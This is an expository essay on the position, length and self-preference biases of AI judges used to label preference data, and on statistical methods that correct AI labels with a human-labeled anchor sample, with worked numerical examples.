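The easiest change to test is swapping the order of the two answers, which should not affect an AI judge's verdict. In 2023 Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tried this on pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases, and in 30% it favored whichever answer came first. An early Claude model kept its verdict in only 23.8%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two small OpenAI models on 29 questions. The first answer won on 72% of questions with GPT-4o-mini and on 59% with GPT-4.1-mini, though with so few questions the 59% is within the range of chance.

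Newer models still have this problem. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested AI judges in English, Urdu, Norwegian, Hindi and Yoruba, and on average they favored the first answer in every language and on every criterion. When judging overall quality, they were consistent in 70.3% of comparisons, chose the first position both times in 16.4%, and chose the second both times in 5.4%. The bias was about twice as strong in English as in Urdu, so a developer can't assume that a figure from one language holds in another.

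Position bias does limited damage if the developer has the labeler compare each pair of answers in both orders. If the labeler chooses the first position both times, the result is a tie, which doesn't mislead anyone but also doesn't show which answer is better. Close pairs are the most likely to end in ties, and the developer may need a person to judge them.

A preference for length is harder to remove, because swapping the order of the answers doesn't change their lengths. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and put a reworded copy of the list before the original, which added words but no information. Two of the three models preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while the third, GPT-4, did so 8.7% of the time. Only the padding had changed, so the test is good evidence of what the models responded to.

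For ordinary answers, people often prefer the longer one too, sometimes with good reason, so *PRIMEAPE* measured how much more often its judges favored the longer answer than people did. The average difference was 4.7 percentage points, or 6.5 without three judges that often failed to give a valid verdict. GPT-4o-mini favored the longer answer 11.3 points more often than people did and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more often, while two smaller models favored it slightly less often.

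A difference of zero on this measure would mean that the labeler favors length exactly as much as people do, but not that either is right to. If annotators prefer some padded answers because they look thorough, a labeler with the same weakness will agree with them more often without scoring worse on this measure. The labeler may also have given some of its correct labels even if they had been wrong, as in Lackey's Almost a Liar.

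Self-preference, in which a model favors its own answers, is the hardest of these biases to measure, because the model's answers may be better. In 2023, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude gave itself one 25% higher, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had too little data to call this a bias. As *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains, simple comparisons mix favoritism with differences in quality, so some researchers use tasks with checkable answers to separate the two.

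*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a model ranks its own answer to a medical question with how other models rank the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. The effect was largest for two GPT models, and the order of presentation didn't explain it. The size of the effect depended on whether it was measured by raw scores or by how often each model's own answer won. Part of it may be genuine misjudgment, since a model tends to mark its own mistakes as correct.

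In the EUDAIMONIA test, the AI judges' favoritism toward their own companies' models was modest. Compared with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.6 points more lenient toward Anthropic's models than toward others. Huang, Zhu and colleagues estimated that the difference was about 4 points for the Claude Opus models after accounting for how differently the two judges treated well-behaved models from any company. All three judges still ranked the 26 chatbots in nearly the same order.

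A stable ranking is enough for someone choosing a chatbot, but training uses the individual labels, and two of these judges agreed on individual replies only 74–86% of the time. Self-preference also works differently in training, where both answers in a pair may come from the same model. The labeler then can't favor one because of who wrote it, but it can still favor the one that sounds more like its own writing, and training would gradually move the model toward that style. If the developer used the same labeler to grade the finished model, that change would look like an improvement. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by having people compare the finished models.

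## Using a human sample to correct AI labels

A developer who finds that an AI labeler favors long answers can still use its labels. He can have people label a random sample of the same pairs, then use the differences between the human and AI labels to correct the AI labels on the rest. The pairs with both kinds of label form the anchor sample.

### Reasons to trust a source

The philosophical case for an anchor sample comes from reductionism about testimony, a view that goes back at least to Hume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if he has positive reasons to think her reliable that don't ultimately rest on testimony. Global reductionists require reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionists require reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion.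 The local requirement is more useful to a developer because AI labelers do well on some tasks and badly on others. An anchor sample supplies local reasons because it records how a particular labeler, given particular instructions, did on similar pairs.

A standard objection to global reductionism is that it leads to a regress. Someone who checks Alice's word against Bill's needs a reason to trust Bill, and if that reason is Carly's word, they need a reason to trust Carly. A developer who checks one AI labeler against another has the same problem. An anchor sample may not end the regress, because an annotator's label can be testimony too.

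Whether it does depends on which of Coyne's jobs the labels do. Designers who label the sample themselves don't rely on anyone else's word, and designers who poll the public are measuring something that each annotator's choice is part of. But designers who ask annotators which advice would get the 200 euros back are relying on the annotators' word, so they need some reason to think the annotators know.

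Non-reductionists hold that a hearer needs no such reasons because he has a default right to believe others, as in Burge's Acceptance Principle. Thomas Reid defended the idea in the eighteenth century by arguing that people are disposed to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker can't be trusted. Non-reductionists add that small children could otherwise learn nothing from their parents, since a three-year-old has no independent evidence that her parents are reliable.

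Reid's grounds for this right are hard to extend to an AI labeler. Training might give the labeler something like a disposition to tell the truth, but the developer is still trying to find out whether it did. The developer also has little sense of when a label that is just a number, such as 0.6, should make him suspicious. Lackey imagines aliens who drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt the report, but it would be irrational simply to accept it. An AI labeler is less alien because it learned from human writing, but that is already a positive reason to trust it, of the kind reductionists ask for.

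The dispute matters less in practice than it may seem to. Non-reductionists hold that we have a default right to trust a labeler, but defeaters override that right, and the known biases toward position, length and a model's own style are defeaters for any labeler that nobody has checked. To restore their warrant, non-reductionists need evidence that the labeler is reliable despite these biases, which is the same evidence reductionists require from the start.

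### Why more AI labels are no substitute

It would be cheaper to remove a known bias by statistics alone, without asking anyone. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, showed in July that this can't work for a bias toward wordy answers. Give each answer a quality θ, let x be 1 if the answer is wordy and 0 if it isn't, and let c be the extra credit the labeler gives for wordiness. Leaving position aside, the labeler picks A over B with probability

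σ(θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B))

Suppose B is the wordy answer and the labeler's choices put it 0.5 ahead. B may be 0.5 better, with no bonus for wordiness (c = 0), or 0.3 worse, with a bonus of 0.8 (c = 0.8). Raising c and lowering the quality of every wordy answer by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we can't distinguish the two cases however many comparisons we collect. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real AI verdicts. The largest sets had about 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest but held no more information about c.

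A "debiased" score in this situation depends on an assumption, which in the standard model is that wordiness and quality are unrelated. When that assumption is false, the correction makes the results worse. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries in which the longer ones tended to be better, the correction reduced the share of the best summaries the method found from 52% to 43%.

Xu and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to show the labeler the same content in a short and a wordy version, so that quality is equal and any preference must come from the wording. This made c measurable in all their tests. However, a person has to decide whether the extra words are empty. The sympathy in answer B, for example, might be padding, or it might be what makes the answer kind.

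The other remedy is to apply the correction only if the corrected verdicts agree with a few trusted labels at least as well as the raw verdicts do. In 6,000 trials at each sample size of ten or more trusted labels, this rule never allowed the correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality. The trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The rule is also cautious: even with 40 trusted labels, it allowed the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was misleading.

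### Correcting an average

A larger human sample allows a correction that needs no theory of what the labeler's bias is. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference, and it dates from 2023. Suppose the chatbot has written a direct answer, like A, and a gentle one, like B, to each of 10,000 requests for personal advice. The developer wants to know how often people would prefer the direct one. The labeler picks it in 70% of the pairs. On another 500 pairs, which he draws at random from the same source, the labeler picks the direct answer 68% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. The estimate is

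AI share − (AI share on the anchor sample − human share on the anchor sample) = 70% − (68% − 60%) = 62%

The labeler overstates the appeal of directness by 8 points on the anchor sample, and because the sample is random, we can reasonably expect about the same error elsewhere. Subtracting this error cancels the labeler's own tendencies. If it picked the direct answer every time, the estimate would be 100% − (100% − 60%) = 60%, which is the human figure. Averaged over many possible samples, the method gives the share of cases in which people would have chosen the direct answer, however good or bad the labeler is. The warrant for the estimate therefore comes from the human choices, and if the annotators had clicked at random, the estimate would have been near 50%.

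The AI labels affect only how precise the estimate is. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, give its variance for N pairs with AI labels alone and n pairs with both:

variance of AI labels / N + variance of (AI label − human label) / n

Count a direct choice as 1 and a gentle one as 0, and suppose the labeler and the annotators disagree on 20% of the anchor sample. An 8-point gap then means that in 70 pairs the labeler picked the direct answer and the annotator the gentle one, and in 30 pairs the reverse. The variance of the difference is 0.20 − 0.08² = 0.1936, and that of the AI labels is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance of the estimate is

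0.21/10,000 + 0.1936/500 ≈ 0.000408

The 500 human labels alone would give a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 500 = 0.00048. Matching the corrected estimate's variance of 0.000408 with human labels only would take 0.24 / 0.000408, or about 590 of them, so the 10,000 AI labels add as much precision as about 90 more human labels. The corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 4 points. Without the correction, the margin would be less than 1 point, but it would be centered on the wrong figure.

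If the labeler disagreed with people on more than about 24% of pairs in this example, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the human labels alone. That is a realistic worry, since the labeler in Lee and colleagues' experiments disagreed with annotators on about 31% of helpfulness pairs. *PPI++* (2023) deals with it by giving the AI labels a weight λ, which shrinks as they become less informative. The best weight is

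λ = covariance of the two kinds of label / [(1 + n/N) × variance of AI labels]

Both picked the direct answer in 270 of the 500 pairs, so the covariance is 0.54 − 0.60 × 0.68 = 0.132. On the anchor sample the AI labels have a variance of 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176, which makes λ about 0.58. The new estimate takes 58% of the corrected figure and 42% of the human one, giving 61.2%. Its variance is

0.24/500 − 0.132² / (0.2176 × 525) ≈ 0.000327

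This is as precise as about 730 human labels.

Another approach is to estimate the labeler's two error rates. When people chose the direct answer, the labeler did too in 270 of 300 pairs, or 90%. When people chose the gentle one, the labeler still picked the direct one in 70 of 200, or 35%. If people prefer the direct answer in a share t of all pairs, the labeler should pick it in 0.90t + 0.35(1 − t) of them. Setting this equal to the labeler's observed rate of 0.70 gives a t of about 64%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates t and the error rates together, and keeps the error rates within a plausible range when there are few human labels. This adds a little bias, but it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. Grouping the pairs by the labeler's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

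### How many human labels the AI can replace

More AI labels would not help the developer much. Dorner and colleagues show that the most he can gain depends on the correlation ρ between the AI and human labels. With unlimited AI labels, each human label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

human labels without them. In the example ρ is about 0.58, so 500 human labels can never be worth more than about 750. To double their worth he would need a ρ of 0.71. If people are evenly split and the labeler errs equally often in both directions, that means agreeing with them on about 85% of pairs, somewhat more than the 80% or so that recent studies of preference pairs have found.

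The agreement rate alone doesn't determine the savings or the bias. At 80% agreement, the labeler's overall share could be exactly right if its errors balanced, or wrong by 20 points if they all went the same way. GPT-4 answered 84% of questions correctly on a standard multiple-choice test. Dorner and colleagues had it grade invented models that were all strictly better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Better models departed from GPT-4's wrong answers more often, so its grades could rank these models in reverse order.

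Their main result is that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Suppose a new model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge grades 900 of the answers correctly. At best, the judge fails all 100 wrong answers, along with 100 right ones. The 800 it passes are all right and need no checking, but each of the 200 it fails is equally likely to be right or wrong. This reduces the variance from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so each human label gives as much information as 1.8 would without the judge. In general, when such a judge fails an answer, the judge is at least as likely to be wrong as the model.

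In their experiments, savings beyond a factor of two were rare and appeared only when the leading models of the time judged much weaker ones. The limit applies when a developer measures the accuracy or win rate of a new model that may be better than any judge he has. He can't avoid the problem by dropping human labels altogether. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a budget between true labels and cheaper human verdicts on which of two AI guesses is closer to the truth. If the share of true labels becomes negligible, the estimate no longer converges to the right answer, however much other data there is.

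### Correcting the training itself

In RLAIF the developer doesn't just need an average. He trains on the labels one by one. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, published in February, apply the same subtraction to DPO, the method that trains a model on pairs without a reward model. Let m be how much more training has raised the log-probability of A than that of B. DPO gives the pair a loss of −log σ(βm) if the label favors A and −log σ(−βm) if it favors B, where β is a constant, and training reduces the average loss. The debiased version is

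average loss with AI labels − average over the anchor sample of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

The bracket is zero when the two labels agree. When the labeler picked A and the annotator picked B, the bracket equals −βm. Subtracting it adds βm to the loss, and training can reduce that term only by moving toward B. On average, the whole expression equals the loss that human labels on every pair would have given.

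The weight w is for cases where the human-labeled answers come from a different source, such as an older chatbot. For each answer, Xia and colleagues divide the probability that the source of the AI-labeled answers (the new source) would write it by the probability that the source of the human-labeled answers (the old source) would, then multiply the two ratios for the pair. If the new source is three times as likely to write the first answer and half as likely to write the second, the pair counts 1.5 times. The weights can't help with answers that the old source would almost never have written. The probability of a long answer is a product over many words, so the ratios can become extreme and a few pairs can dominate the correction. The weights also don't adjust for new kinds of request.

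To test the method, Xia and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the labels in complete sets of preference labels to imitate an AI labeler, then restored the original label on a fifth of the pairs. In another test, a small Qwen3 model was the labeler and a larger one stood in for people, and the two agreed on 62% of pairs.

| Task | Uncorrected mixture | Debiased | All original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
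| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as labeler | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The figures are win rates for the trained models. In the first three rows, the correction closed between 77% and 92% of the gap between the mixture and the full set of labels. But random flips are an easy test because they have no systematic bias. In the last row, which uses a real model's errors, the correction closed about 60% of the gap. For the film reviews, the "human" labels came from GPT-4o mini. Xia and colleagues didn't train a model on the human fifth alone, so their results can't show whether adding the AI labels helped.

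Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, did make that comparison in September. They also dropped the requirement that the correction be unbiased. However many AI labels there are, an unbiased correction keeps an error that only more human labels can reduce. If the labeler's bias is small, correcting it fully may add more noise than it removes. The best share of the correction to apply, when AI labels are plentiful, is

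a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the labeler's bias and S/n is the variance that a full correction would leave. Frankel and colleagues apply this to the steps of training, but it works for the advice example too. There B is 0.08 and S is about 0.16, so with 500 anchor pairs a is 0.95 and the developer should apply nearly all of the correction. With 50 anchor pairs he should apply two-thirds of it. If the bias were only 1 point, he should apply about a quarter even with 500. He doesn't know B in advance, so the method keeps adjusting a during training.

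A reward model trained this way picked the preferred answer 77% of the time when humans labeled 1% of the pairs and a simulated labeler, wrong 20% of the time, labeled the rest. Training with an unbiased correction reached 70%, and training on the human labels alone reached 64%. In a DPO test, the method scored 72% with 5% human labels, while training without AI labels scored 68% with 30% human labels.

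Most of these errors were random flips again, but one test used real reward models as labelers, with human labels on 5% of pairs. A labeler that agreed with people 74% of the time raised accuracy to 78%, from 66% for human labels alone. Even a labeler with random, untrained scores, which agreed with people half the time, raised it to 71%. Its labels contain no information about what people prefer, so some of the method's advantage must come from something else, perhaps steadier training.

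The lower error comes with less human warrant. If the developer applies a quarter of the correction, three-quarters of the labeler's bias stays in the result. He is then relying on his estimate that the bias is small, which he made from the same few human labels.

### Showing the labeler what people thought

Researchers can also show human labels to the AI labeler before it judges. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to compare messages that an AI agent might send on a user's behalf. The annotators marked where a message leaked private information or left out something important, and explained their choices. Tamber and colleagues argue that human judgment partly defines what counts as a privacy violation, so a model can't determine this by reasoning alone. Human judgment also seems to partly define how much awkwardness is worth risking for 200 euros.

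They then had four recent models judge new messages written for the same requests. The models' verdicts on leaks agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.47 without the annotations and 0.71 with them in the prompt. Some increase was to be expected because all four models had the same annotations. A comparison with the researchers' own labels is better evidence, though it covers only 60 messages. The models' average kappa with these labels was 0.45 without annotations, 0.54 with annotations on the other message in the pair, and 0.59 with annotations on the message itself. The annotators' majority verdict scored 0.62.

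Unlike the statistical corrections, this improves individual labels, and it lets people's reasons count as well as their choices. After training with an annotated judge, a small Qwen3 model wrote messages that neither leaked nor omitted anything 28% of the time, up from 13%. Training with a reward model based on the same people's labels, but not their explanations, gave 18%. However, people have to comment on every request used in training, whereas one anchor sample can correct the average for any number of pairs.

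### Single pairs, human mistakes and new cases

The developer can't tell from a corrected share of 62% whether the direct answer is better for the user who lent the 200 euros. But he can use the anchor sample to interpret the labeler's verdict. People agreed with the labeler in 270 of the 340 pairs where it picked the direct answer, so when it picks that answer, there is a 79% chance that an annotator would too.

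But that is an average over every kind of request. If 50 of the 500 anchor pairs are about money, the labeler's bias on those pairs is uncertain by about 12 points either way, more than the 8 points he is trying to correct. The labeler might overrate directness in questions about money and underrate it in questions about grief, and a single correction would then be wrong for both.

All of these methods treat a difference between the AI labeler and the human annotators as the labeler's error. Suppose that the labeler prefers the direct answer in 70% of pairs, as people would if they thought the matter over, but hurried annotators choose it in only 60%. The correction then makes the labeler's estimate less accurate. This danger grows as models produce work that is harder to check, and Dorner and colleagues note that even experts find it increasingly difficult to evaluate new models. If annotators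 can't follow a long proof or program, they choose the answer that looks more convincing, and the correction shifts the AI labels toward those choices.

The correction also goes out of date. Suppose that after some weeks of training the chatbot's direct answers have changed, and the labeler now picks them in 80% of pairs but overstates their appeal by 15 points. The old correction of 8 points gives 72%, but the right figure is 65%. This tends to happen because training makes overrated answers more common, and an anchor sample from before the training contains few of them. The developer therefore has to keep buying human labels as long as the answers keep changing. How many he needs depends on how fast the labeler's errors change, which he can learn only from new human labels.
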